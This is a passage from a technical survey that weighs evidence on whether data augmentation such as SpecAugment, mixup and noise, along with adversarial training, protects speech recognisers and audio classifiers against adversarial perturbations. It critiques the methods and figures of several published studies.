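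A failed attack has no first success, so it's unclear how to count it in an average of steps to first success. Pizzi and colleagues don't say how they handled these cases, though they describe all their averages as covering 300 examples. Their figures rule out counting each failure as 3,000 steps. On Seq2seq 1 with the full mix, the 78 failures alone would have brought the average to 780, but the reported average is 479. In the speed regime, the 42 failures would have contributed 420 steps to the average, which is reported as 323.

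The averages most likely leave out failed attacks, which makes a model look easier to attack than it is, because the clips that resisted longest aren't counted. If every failure counts as 3,000 steps, the least it could have needed under these attack settings, the averages for Seq2seq 1 become about 751 steps without augmentation, 698 with speed changes and 1,134 with the full mix. The full mix then raises the average by about half instead of by 6%. Leaving out failures makes little difference for wav2vec and the transformer, because almost every attack on them succeeded.

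The loudness figures may have the opposite problem. The attack lowers its cap on the perturbation only after it hits the target, so a clip on which it never succeeds keeps a loud perturbation. If the averages include these clips, some of the extra noise on Seq2seq 1 reflects the larger number of failures, and the noise needed for a successful attack rose by less than the table suggests.

The strict definition of success also leaves out partial successes. For Seq2seq 1 with the full mix, the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence was 14.89% across all 300 clips. The successes contributed no errors, so the 78 failures must have averaged around 57%, assuming target sentences of similar length, which means the attacker still got roughly two fifths of the words in those clips.

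Pizzi and colleagues later expanded the study, and a web page of sound samples for *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* includes an example of such a failure. The speaker reads "but you know more about that than I do sir", and the attacker's target was "yes my dear Watson I have solved the mystery". The unaugmented sequence-to-sequence model produced the target exactly, while the model trained with the full mix produced "yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements". The attack on the second model failed by the study's definition, but the transcript shares only the word "I" with what the speaker said.

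The page has two more Carlini–Wagner samples, and in both the fully augmented model again output neither the attacker's target nor the original sentence. Three hand-picked clips can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a 26% failure rate for the attacker doesn't mean 26% of clips were transcribed correctly. Augmentation may stop an attacker from making the model output a specific command but do little against one who only wants to ruin the transcript.

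### A wider margin or a slower attack?

The louder perturbations suggest a wider margin, but the 3,000-iteration limit makes this less certain, because the attack can make a perturbation quieter only in the iterations left after its first success. On average, the attack had about 2,660 iterations left against wav2vec with speed changes and about 2,850 against the unaugmented model. This 7% reduction seems too small to explain a doubling of the perturbation's peak.

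However, if the gradient is less helpful at every stage, each later reduction in loudness also takes longer, and the attack makes fewer of them in the time it has. Running the same attack for 10,000 iterations would test this. If the gap in loudness closed, speed augmentation would only have slowed the attack, but if it remained, that particular model would have a wider margin.

The same doubt applies to the 78 failures on Seq2seq 1. Pizzi and colleagues used the attack settings of an existing software package instead of tuning them for each model. The comparison is fair in the sense that every model faced the same procedure. But a determined attacker would change the step size, loosen the starting cap or run the attack longer on the clips where it failed, and would probably succeed on some of them.

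The expanded study adds two attacks that don't use gradients, and uses both in untargeted form. The Alzantot attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a pool of altered clips, retains those that damage the transcript most, and combines and mutates them. The Kenansville attack removes weak frequency components from the clip.

On the sample page, augmented models tend to do better against both the Alzantot and Kenansville attacks. In one Alzantot example, the word error rate was 57% without augmentation, 43% with speed changes and 29% with the full mix, all at a segmental signal-to-noise ratio of about 13.5 decibels. In the other, the rates were 58%, 58% and 33%. With the full mix, the rates in the two Kenansville examples fell from 42% to 17% and from 20% to 10%, but the noise levels differed between models, so these rates aren't directly comparable. The page uses all four examples to illustrate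 its conclusion that augmentation helps, and they shouldn't be treated as averages.

Even good average results against these two attacks would be little evidence of robustness, because the attacks are weak. Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj, who wrote the attack software that Pizzi and colleagues used, tested both attacks on a range of recognisers in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022). The genetic attack raised the word error rate by only 8 to 20 percentage points at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. Its inventors had tested it on Speech Commands, a much easier dataset of single spoken words. Kenansville had no significant effect at ratios above 20 decibels, and at lower ratios a listener could easily hear the distortion.

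Olivier and Raj suggest that poorer recordings may explain why Kenansville had looked stronger in its original evaluation. The samples its inventors published start from lower-quality recordings than LibriSpeech's, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise. Noise augmentation makes such speech easier to recognise, which alone could lower Kenansville's success rate.

The transfer test that Carlini and colleagues recommend would be a more demanding check. Here, perturbations computed on the recogniser trained without augmentation would be tested on the one trained with it.

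### Did any of these models train with SpecAugment?

Pizzi and colleagues describe the speed regime as resampling only. They list speed changes, background sound and reverberation as the components of the full mix. They cite both original SpecAugment papers in connection with that mix but never mention masking parts of the input.

The study refers readers to SpeechBrain for the training parameters, so it is still unclear what the speed regime included. Toolkits like SpeechBrain supply ready-made training configurations, called recipes, and a recipe can combine several operations under one name. If the recipe for the speed regime also dropped random frequency bands and stretches of time, the experiment came close to testing SpecAugment-style masking. This is unconfirmed, and the study's own description gives no reason to assume it.

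If the speed regime did include masking, it would be the better guide to masking's effect, since it has neither background noise nor reverberation. Compared with no augmentation, the attacker succeeded on one fewer clip out of 300 against wav2vec, seven fewer against Seq2seq 1, about four more against Seq2seq 2 and the same number against the transformer. The number of steps to first success more than doubled for wav2vec, fell by 29% for Seq2seq 1 and barely changed for the other two. Masking would then have slowed attacks on wav2vec but barely changed how often attacks succeeded against any of the four recognisers.

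If the recipe didn't include masking, the study doesn't test SpecAugment directly. It still tests the broader idea that varied training data also makes models more robust to adversarial attacks. Pizzi and colleagues suspect that the gains came from having more, and more varied, training data rather than from any particular distortion. That would be encouraging for SpecAugment, which also adds variety, but their design doesn't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require a model trained on additional clean speech without distortion.

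### Does coping with natural noise help against attacks?

Pizzi and colleagues note that image researchers disagree about whether data augmentation protects against adversarial attacks, and argue that findings about images don't carry over directly to speech. For instance, someone attacking a speech recogniser can hide a perturbation beneath louder sounds so that listeners don't hear it.

In the study, robustness to background noise was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Wav2vec was by far the best recogniser in noise, with an error rate near 5%, but the attack succeeded on essentially every clip. The unaugmented versions of the other three had almost the same error rate in noise, between 19.5% and 21.1%, but the attack needed 454, 107 and 19 steps against them. Accuracy on clean speech didn't predict resistance either. The full augmentation mix cut the transformer's clean error rate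 from 9.90% to 8.51%, the largest such improvement in the study, but the transformer remained just as easy to attack.

When the same recogniser is trained in different ways, its robustness to noise and its robustness to attack seem more closely related. The full mix cut the error rate in noise from 19.52% to 11.51% for Seq2seq 1 and from 21.08% to 14.35% for Seq2seq 2, and it also made both harder to attack. It hardly changed the other two recognisers' performance in noise or resistance to attack. Augmentation may help against attacks only when the network still has something to learn from it. Pizzi and colleagues point out that wav2vec's pre-training probably included noisy speech, so even its "unaugmented" version had probably been trained on some. But wav2vec with speed changes doesn't fit this pattern, because its resistance to attack rose while its performance in noise barely changed.

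Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser, is a stronger test of whether varied training data protects against attacks, because its robustness to noise comes from training on a massive and diverse body of speech. Olivier and Raj attacked it and found that this training did not make it as robust to adversarial perturbations as to random noise. This suggests that ordinary variety in the training data is not enough.

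Whisper also has a weakness that a single-language recogniser can't have. It identifies the language of a clip as well as transcribing it, and a small perturbation can easily make it pick the wrong language. For languages with little training data, that mistake alone is enough to make the whole transcript wrong. The attacker doesn't have to steer individual words, and a single perturbation can work on many utterances. Adding a dedicated defence restored some robustness, but it left Whisper with a word error rate of 9% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, which is high for such easy speech.

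Whisper does better when the attacker is more constrained. *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack* (2025) used an evolutionary search, without access to gradients, to find one perturbation that would disrupt many clips. A perturbation developed on a single recording worked on others, but it disrupted Whisper less than the other recognisers. This is consistent with the white-box results, because a sound that has to work on every clip can't be tailored to any one of them. It therefore behaves somewhat more like ordinary noise, which Whisper handles well.

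That relative strength may not protect other recognisers from attacks developed on Whisper. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed attacks using only the publicly available Whisper-small, then tested them on recognisers whose weights they didn't use. They altered the features that a self-supervised speech model (one trained on recordings without transcripts) extracts from the clip, rather than adding noise to the waveform. A vocoder then turned the altered features back into a speech-like sound. The attack raised the word error rate by 26.6 points more than the best previous method, and by 36.2 points more against models with various training-time defences.

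These figures compare one attack with another, so they don't show how much any defence helped. But they expose a gap in experiments like that of Pizzi and colleagues, who measured only perturbations added to the waveform. Even if an attacker needed a louder added perturbation to fool a recogniser, a resynthesised clip could still fool it.

Robustness to noise may even help the attacker in one kind of attack. Many black-box attacks on commercial services start from a recording of the target phrase rather than an unrelated clip. The attacker distorts the phrase until people no longer recognise it but the service still does. A recogniser that copes well with distortion will still transcribe the phrase when people can no longer understand it.

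*ALIF* (2024), which describes such an attack, looked for this effect in five commercial recognisers. The experimenters mixed white noise and everyday sounds into 200 LibriSpeech sentences and measured how much each service's error rate rose. Amazon's service was fairly robust to noise, and Google's was the most sensitive. This matched their experience with the attack, since they could produce working examples against Amazon relatively easily but none of high quality against Google. The evidence is thin because it covers only five services, relies on an informal impression of difficulty, and compares services that differ in many ways besides their robustness to noise. Still, the mechanism is plausible, so a developer who adds noise augmentation to force white-box attacks to be slightly louder could also make it easier to hide a command in what sounds like noise.

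## Classifiers of speakers, sounds and images trained with and without augmentation

A classifier that gives each clip one label is easier to test than a speech recogniser, because an untargeted attack either changes the label or fails. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks on two audio classifiers that differ only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment, although a small result inside a larger paper would be easy to miss.

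The audio experiments closest to this question used speed changes, mixing or white noise. Augmentation helped protect emotion recognisers against fairly weak attacks, but it gave a speaker recogniser no measurable protection against a strong one. Experiments on images are more thorough, and their results depend on the kind of augmentation.

### The missing test of SpecAugment

Separate papers have studied adversarial attacks and augmentation in deepfake detection, the task of telling synthetic speech from real speech. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) runs FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on a range of detectors. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) compares versions of one detector fine-tuned with and without augmentation, but on ordinary corruptions. The augmentations were pitch shifting, time stretching and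 two kinds of compression, and the largest gains came on compressed audio. Attacking both versions would show whether the gains extend to adversarial perturbations. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) describes SpecAugment and lists adversarial inputs among those that augmentation is meant to help a detector handle, but this is not a measured result.

Studies of other tasks come about as close to answering the question. For keyword spotting (recognising single spoken commands), Ye, Ciccarelli and Kulis (2024), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Audio Augmentation for Keyword Spotting*, combined SpecAugment with training examples altered using gradients to make the model's predictions more uncertain. They aimed to improve recognition and evaluated the method on that. *Multitask Learning from Augmented Auxiliary Data for Improving Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) combines SpecAugment with speed changes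 and mixup (blending two clips and their labels), and also trains the network to identify which of the three it received. Because the training set includes all three, even if the network resisted attacks, that would be little evidence about the effect of SpecAugment's masking in particular.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the best argument that SpecAugment should help, in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*. Their network labels the sounds in AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips. They computed a single perturbation meant to disrupt every clip, added it to the spectrograms, and in some runs confined it to certain frequency bands or to half the time steps. The table gives the network's mean average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every correct label above every wrong one. The budgets, which limit the size of the perturbation,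 are in the L2 norm.

| Where the perturbation could act | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no attack) | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| Whole spectrogram | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| Lowest 20 of 64 bands | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Next 20 bands | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 bands | 0.266 | 0.121 |
| First half of the clip | 0.274 | 0.171 |
| Second half of the clip | 0.272 | 0.169 |

Attacks on the lowest bands did the most damage, so Li and colleagues conclude that the features there matter a lot to the network but aren't robust. They suggest that this partly explains SpecAugment's success, because hiding non-robust bands forces a model to learn more robust features.

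They offer this to explain better accuracy on ordinary test data, and they didn't compare models trained with and without masks under attack. Their argument is also incomplete, because SpecAugment picks its bands at random and so hides robust and non-robust ones alike. Masking also only removes evidence, so a model can learn to classify without a band and still rely on it when an attack puts false evidence there.

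Their attack was also weaker than it could have been. An attacker who may change the whole spectrogram can change only the lowest 20 bands, so the unrestricted attack should do at least as much damage as the restricted one. It did clearly less damage, probably because 10 to 30 gradient steps were too few to find the worst perturbation. Still, an attack confined to a few bands ought to be the easiest kind for a SpecAugment-trained model to withstand, so repeating this one on such a model would be a good test of the conjecture.

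### Emotion recognisers under weak attacks

The best controlled comparison in audio comes from speech emotion recognition. In *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020) trained four network designs to classify recordings of ten speakers as angry, happy, neutral or sad. Each design had a version without augmentation, one with speed changes of 10% either way, one with mixup applied to the spectrograms, and one with both. They repeated every evaluation ten times, which Pizzi and colleagues didn't do for speech recognisers.

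They attacked the models with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several FGSM steps and is close to PGD. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of ε = 0.08. The table also includes results with ordinary background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The scores are their best design's average recall over the four emotions, so guessing would score 25%. Without augmentation, attacks or added noise, this design scored 64.1%.

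| Training | Background noise | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 37.1% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Speed changes | 40.8% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Mixup | 42.5% | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.0% | 37.4% |

Every kind of augmentation improved the score under both attacks, in this design and the other three. The standard deviations are between 1.0 and 1.6 points, so the combined gains of 8.8 points against FGSM and 4.6 against BIM are unlikely to be due to chance. These results are evidence that augmentation can raise robust accuracy in an audio classifier.

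However, the attacks were weak. An untargeted white-box attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so a strong one should push recall far below the 25% that guessing achieves. BIM left recall at 32.8% even on the unaugmented model, and FGSM did little more damage than noise from kitchens, traffic and cafeterias. Latif and colleagues don't give the number or size of BIM's steps. They also don't say how the values in their spectrograms are scaled, so we can't tell how loud a change of 0.08 is.

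Across the four designs, the two augmentations together added 8.0 to 9.3 points against the one-step attack but 4.6 to 5.7 against the stronger, iterative one. If the gain keeps shrinking with longer attacks, most of it would disappear. Some of the gain may also reflect better recognition in general. Latif and colleagues report no scores for the augmented models on clean speech from the same collection, so their results cannot rule this out.

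### White noise and a stronger attack

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, used a much longer attack. Their classifier identifies which of 251 LibriSpeech readers is speaking. In one ablation (an experiment that changes one factor), they compared ordinary training with training on a mix of clean clips and clips with added white Gaussian noise. They scaled the noise by the same ε that the attacker could use, and computed the attacks directly on the waveform.

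They ran this comparison at only one budget, ε = 0.002, which gives the attacked clips a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. PGD took 100 steps of ε/5 each.

| Test | Accuracy without noise augmentation | Accuracy with noise augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 94% | 95% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.002 | 25% | 17% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ε = 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

Jati and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation wasn't effective. They suggest that an attack can produce more novel noise than a random generator. The result fits the linear model discussed earlier, in which random noise mostly cancels out.

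Training on this noise gave no useful protection against PGD at ε = 0.002. Both models fell to 0% accuracy, so the result can't show whether the noise moved the decision boundary a little. Even a quieter attack might not reveal a difference, since PGD also reduced the unaugmented model to 0% at 40 decibels.

The lower FGSM score does not prove that noise made the model weaker. Against the unaugmented classifier, FGSM did less damage as its budget rose above the smallest value tested, presumably because a single large step overshoots. This erratic behavior makes FGSM a poor basis for ranking two models eight points apart. The ablation does show that quiet white noise cannot replace adversarial training, which kept accuracy at 43% under the same PGD attack.

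The noise was also very quiet compared with that used in speech training, where background sound can be as loud as the speaker. Rajput and colleagues' theorem suggests that random noise has to be far larger than the margin it is meant to provide, so louder noise might have helped more. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) gives a little more evidence against relying on noise, because random noise in the training examples protected an emotion recogniser less well than a defence based on a generative network. The perturbations in that paper came from a black-box method, so the result is only weak evidence about attackers who have the gradients.

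SpecAugment would have been easy to add to the speaker experiment. The classifier has only 219,000 weights, trains in 30 passes through the data and already takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, and the code is public.

### Environmental sounds: the same success for fewer gradients

In a 2022 study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues expanded their sound collections with altered copies of each clip, and also trained models without the copies for comparison. A side result was that they could fool the models trained without the copies about as often as the others, with fewer gradient computations. The reduction came "mainly" from two of the six attacks.

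The two attacks are the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few cells of the spectrogram at a time, choosing those that most favour the wrong label. FGSM always uses exactly one gradient, so augmentation couldn't have changed that number. Augmentation apparently made little difference to the number of gradients used by the other three attacks, DeepFool and two versions of BIM.

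Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't report the size of the saving. They publish gradient counts for the augmented models (91 to 801 per batch for JSMA and 1,149 to 4,879 for Carlini–Wagner) but no matching counts for the unaugmented ones. They state the result in one sentence, which appears in the same form in an earlier version, *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020). The attacks ran on random batches of 100 clips, and neither version gives a measure of variation.

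Even the type of augmentation is unclear. Both versions first describe it as pitch shifting by factors of 0.75, 0.9, 1.15 and 1.5, which raises or lowers a sound without changing its length. When they discuss the effect of removing it, they call it time stretching, which changes the length without changing the pitch. Removing it reportedly lowered accuracy by 0.056%, 0.036% and 0.029% for the three kinds of spectrogram. If these figures are correct, the augmentation barely affected accuracy, but the percentage signs may be a mistake, in which case the losses were about 3% to 6%.

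The comparison is appropriate in that it measures how much effort an attack takes at roughly equal success rates. But without the perturbation sizes, we can't tell whether the augmented models had wider margins or only gradients that were less useful to the attacker. The result supports the idea that augmentation can slow some attacks, but not that it stops any.

### Sound classifiers trained with mixup

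Mixup in particular might improve robustness because it encourages a model's output to change gradually between examples. When a training clip blends 70% dog bark and 30% siren, the model has to divide its prediction in the same proportion. This gradual change could make it harder for a small perturbation to switch the label.

In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues attacked a network of this kind, which sorts clips into 41 classes, such as clarinet and gunshot, and labels 81% of test clips correctly. They ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,600 clips, with a random wrong class as the target for each, and it succeeded on 1,479 (92%). They had tuned the attack for speed and stopped it once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels, so a slower attack would probably have succeeded more often.

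The perturbations also worked on models whose weights the attack hadn't used. They changed the label on 41% and 44% of the relevant clips for two networks with the same input format, but on only 9% and 4.5% for two networks that process the sound differently. All of these models were trained with mixup, so mixup doesn't prevent attacks or stop them from transferring.

Mixup might still have made the attacks harder, but the 92% success rate can't show this without a comparison to the same network trained without mixup. If the attack succeeded on 99% of clips against that network, mixup would have helped a little, whereas a rate of 85% would mean mixup had made the attacks easier.

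The study includes two versions of the network trained without mixup. The attack succeeded on 1,416 clips against one and 1,414 against the other, about 88% in both cases, so these versions were slightly harder to attack. But Subramanian and colleagues also trained them to reproduce the probabilities given by another classifier, itself trained with mixup, instead of the true labels. The lower success rate could come from this copying, the absence of mixup or chance differences between training runs.

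The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also affect robustness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) compares copies of one network trained on short spoken commands with three optimisers. Test accuracy was similar, but the models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were more robust. With Adam, accuracy fell from 85% on clean clips to 10% under the strongest L∞ attack. A comparison of augmentation therefore has to hold the optimiser constant, as well as the network and the data.

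### What the image experiments found

Image researchers have tested augmentation against attacks far more often than audio researchers have, and their methods closely resemble ones used in audio. Cutout blanks a square patch of a picture, much as SpecAugment blanks a strip of a spectrogram. Mixup blends two pictures, and manifold mixup does the blending inside the network. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and divides the label between the two. "Classical" augmentation means common changes such as rotating a picture, flipping it or shifting its colours.

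Earlier papers on these methods reached conflicting conclusions. The papers that introduced mixup, CutMix and manifold mixup all reported better resistance to attacks, while a later study found that mixup reduced resistance and CutMix made no difference. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflict to how the experiments were designed. All the studies they reviewed had added the new method on top of classical augmentation, and nearly all had used a single fixed schedule for how many images to alter. The later study had also used adversarial training, and another paper had measured ordinary corruptions instead of attacks. The results on attacks aren't all comparable either, because some came from one-step FGSM and others from PGD.

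To separate these factors, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They tried each method alone and with classical augmentation, altered from 10% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged three training runs for each setting. They did not use adversarial training. They also included images generated by a diffusion model, but only for CIFAR-10.

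Their main measure is the risk under attack, which is the share of test images that the model gets wrong after PGD, or one minus robust accuracy. They plot it against the ordinary error rate, and a useful augmentation should lower both. The table lists their conclusions relative to a model trained with no augmentation.

| Method | Clean accuracy, used alone | Robustness, used alone | Robustness, with classical augmentation |
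|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | much better | much better | – |
| Cutout | slightly better | slightly worse | much better |
| Mixup | slightly worse | much worse | slightly better |
| CutMix | much better | much worse | slightly better |
| Manifold mixup | much better | much worse | slightly better |
| Diffusion images | much worse | about the same | slightly better |

The last column shows how earlier researchers could have credited mixup with robustness that came from classical augmentation (rotation, flipping and colour changes). A model trained with both is more robust than one trained with neither, but less robust than one trained with classical augmentation alone, so mixup removed part of the benefit. Models also became less robust as mixup or CutMix altered a larger share of the images, whereas cutout's effect stayed small at every share.

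Training with CutMix alone made the classifier much more accurate on clean images but also much easier to attack. Better accuracy therefore doesn't imply robustness, and SpecAugment's large improvements in word error rate are no evidence that it protects a model.

Classical augmentation made these models less fragile, but it would be a stretch to call them secure. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues deliberately chose attack budgets just large enough to show differences between models. Their L∞ budget was 1/255, about an eighth of the 0.031 used in the test of thermometer encoding described earlier. Even so, the plotted risk under attack on CIFAR-10 runs from about 50% to 95%, so the best models still misclassified roughly half of the images.

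### Why mixing might make a model more fragile

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues propose two further measures to explain the pattern. The first, decision-function roughness, is the share of random changes of size ε that alter the model's prediction:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(y_{ij})\big]$$

Here s is the number of test images, and y_{ij} is one of n random points at distance ε from image x_i. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction f changes and 0 if it doesn't. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so sampling only the surface loses little. Models with rougher decision functions were also easier to attack, and heavier use of mixup made the function rougher.

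They present roughness as an approximation of the chance that *some* point within distance ε changes the prediction, but this overstates what it measures. On CIFAR-10, the plotted roughness lies between about 0.3% and 1%, while PGD caused errors on at least half of the images with the same budgets. Images that the models already misclassified can explain only a small part of that gap. Roughness is an average over random directions, so it misses almost everything an attacker finds. It can help rank similar models but can't estimate how often an attack will succeed.

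Spuriousness, the other measure, is calculated from the training pictures rather than the trained model. Earlier researchers had built one set of images from features that survive attacks and another from "non-robust" features, which predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues took 10,000 augmented pictures for each method, summarised each picture in 100 numbers, and checked how often its nearest neighbour came from the non-robust set. Pictures made by mixup and CutMix were closest to that set, followed by those made by cutout and then those made by classical augmentation.

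This fits the idea that mixing teaches a model to rely on patterns an attacker can exploit. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of methods, and closeness in a summary computed by another network only indirectly indicates what a classifier has learned.

### Is SpecAugment more like cutout or like rotation?

The image results suggest opposite effects for SpecAugment, depending on how it is classified. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues count time and frequency masking as classical augmentation, because experts designed it to imitate real conditions such as a filter that removes part of the spectrum. Classical augmentation raised robustness considerably. But masking is nearly the same operation as cutout, which they class as general-purpose and which slightly lowered robustness when used alone. They ran no audio experiments that could show which result applies to SpecAugment.

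The comparison with cutout seems more informative, because a network responds to how the input was altered, not why. Rotating a picture or shifting its colours changes almost every pixel, while cutout leaves most pixels untouched, just as SpecAugment usually leaves most of a spectrogram's cells untouched. If the comparison holds, masking alone should have little effect on robust accuracy and might reduce it slightly. Speed changes are more like rotation because they alter the whole clip and keep the label, and they did help the emotion recognisers.

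The analogy between image augmentation and SpecAugment is loose. A cutout patch may cover only background, whereas a SpecAugment mask always runs the full height or length of the spectrogram, and stronger SpecAugment policies can remove most of the spectrogram. The classical augmentation in the image study also combined rotation, flipping and colour changes, so it is unclear which of them was responsible for the result.

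Mixup shows that it is risky to apply results from image classifiers to audio. It made image classifiers much easier to attack, but it protected Latif and colleagues' emotion recognisers slightly better than speed changes did. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, since the image study used PGD while the emotion study used FGSM and an evidently weak version of BIM. Mixup may also help more when a model has only ten speakers to learn from. The image study has better controls, so its result deserves more weight until someone repeats the audio test with a stronger attack.

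An L∞ budget on an image limits the change to every pixel the network reads, but an L∞ budget on a waveform does not directly limit the change to each cell of a log-mel spectrogram. Because the logarithm is steepest near zero, a tiny amount of added energy can produce a large jump in a quiet cell. An attacker can therefore make big changes in the pauses and weak frequency bands by adding very little sound. Training with masks exposes a model to large changes in whole strips of cells, but the masked cells always take the same neutral value, while an attacker chooses the values that mislead the model most.

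*Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) notes that several image studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but doesn't expect the advantage to carry over to audio. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues say that their own results may not hold outside images, but they recommend using the same testing method in other domains. For SpecAugment, that would mean training models with masks alone, with speed changes alone and with both, at several masking strengths, then attacking every model in the same way.

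## Adversarial training, alone and combined with augmentation

Adding white noise to the training data gave the speaker recogniser described above no protection against PGD, but adversarial training kept its accuracy under that attack at 43%. Adversarial training requires far more computation than augmentation, and it protects only against attacks roughly as strong as those used in training. Experiments on images, and a few on audio, suggest that augmentation helps more when combined with adversarial training than when used instead of it.

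### The training loop

The min-max objective given earlier asks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can find that perturbation exactly for a deep network, so training uses the result of a short attack instead. Jati and colleagues minimise a mixture of the losses on the clean and the attacked clip:

$$(1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x+\delta_K, y), \qquad \delta_K \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

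Here δ_K is the perturbation that K steps of PGD produce, and w, which they set to 0.5, is the share of attention that attacked clips receive. Each update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clips and their correct labels, and start a perturbation for each clip at zero or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the loss's gradient with respect to the waveform.
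3. Move every sample of the perturbation by the step size in the direction that raises the loss, and cut it back to ε wherever it exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps. The weights stay fixed throughout.
5. Run the network on the attacked clips and the clean ones, and adjust the weights to lower the combined loss.

The perturbations are then useless because they were computed for the old weights, and the next batch needs new ones. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per update. The attack adds K more of each, so ten attack steps make training take roughly eleven times as long, or slightly less because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. Even with their small network, Jati and colleagues didn't have the compute for more than ten steps.

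### A speaker recogniser under longer attacks

Setting K to 1 and training on FGSM examples only about doubles the computation needed for training. Jati and colleagues tried this, ten-step PGD, and adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the network when a small change in the sound causes a large change in its output. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs. All the L∞ attacks had a budget of ε = 0.002, the same as in training.

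| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM examples | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples, 10 steps | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

Training on FGSM examples lowered the network's accuracy on clean speech and did not improve its accuracy against FGSM. Lipschitz regularisation nearly doubled accuracy under FGSM and also raised clean accuracy, but PGD attacks still succeeded every time. Testing it only with FGSM would have made it look like a good defence.

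Only the network trained on PGD examples resisted the attack. Its accuracy was about 48% against 10 steps, 45% against 20 and 43% against 100. The last 80 steps lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, which suggests that training did more than slow the attack, since accuracy should otherwise have kept falling towards zero. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps are enough to bring the perturbation to the edge of the permitted region. With steps of ε/5, five in a consistent direction would reach it, so the attack probably used most of the later steps to search along the edge.

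A flat curve shows that this attack has little left to gain, but it doesn't rule out perturbations that the attack missed. An attack stuck on a misleading gradient would level off too. FGSM did less damage than PGD here, which is reassuring because that should happen when the gradient is useful. Random restarts and gradient-free attacks would be a better check.

The 9% in the last column is harder to interpret. Jati and colleagues think the defence failed because training had used L∞ perturbations, and the geometry supports this explanation. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so a perturbation that changes every sample by ε has an L2 length of 400ε. A perturbation that changes a single sample by slightly more than ε has an L2 length of only slightly more than ε, yet it already lies outside the region covered in training. An attacker with an L2 budget can therefore leave that region by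 concentrating the change in a few samples.

The L2 attack also has no fixed cap on perturbation size, so its success rate is hard to compare with those of the other attacks. Its average signal-to-noise ratio was about 75 decibels, against about 30 for PGD, but this average isn't reported separately for the defended network. If the ratio was similar for that network, nearly all the L2 perturbations would also have fit within the L∞ budget, and the 43% is too optimistic. If the attack needed much louder perturbations against that network, the 9% partly reflects the missing cap.

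In *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2021) made the training attacks more varied. They designed the perturbations to scatter the network's internal features and shrink the margin between classes, as well as to maximise the usual classification loss. Varied attacks are a sensible remedy for a defence that covers too narrow a set of perturbations, though each new loss makes training more complicated.

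### Why a defence is claimed only within a budget

*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) tested one-step adversarial training on networks that classify environmental sounds from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. The training helped against six kinds of attack, but attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation could still fool the defended networks more than 90% of the time. Every robustness claim needs such a limit, because an unlimited perturbation can turn a recording of a dog into a recording of a siren, and "siren" is then the correct label.

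The defence may still have been useful despite this high rate, because an unlimited attack ought to succeed against any model. A defence can help by forcing the attacker to add enough noise to make the attack audible. The training somewhat reduced the networks' accuracy on clean sounds.

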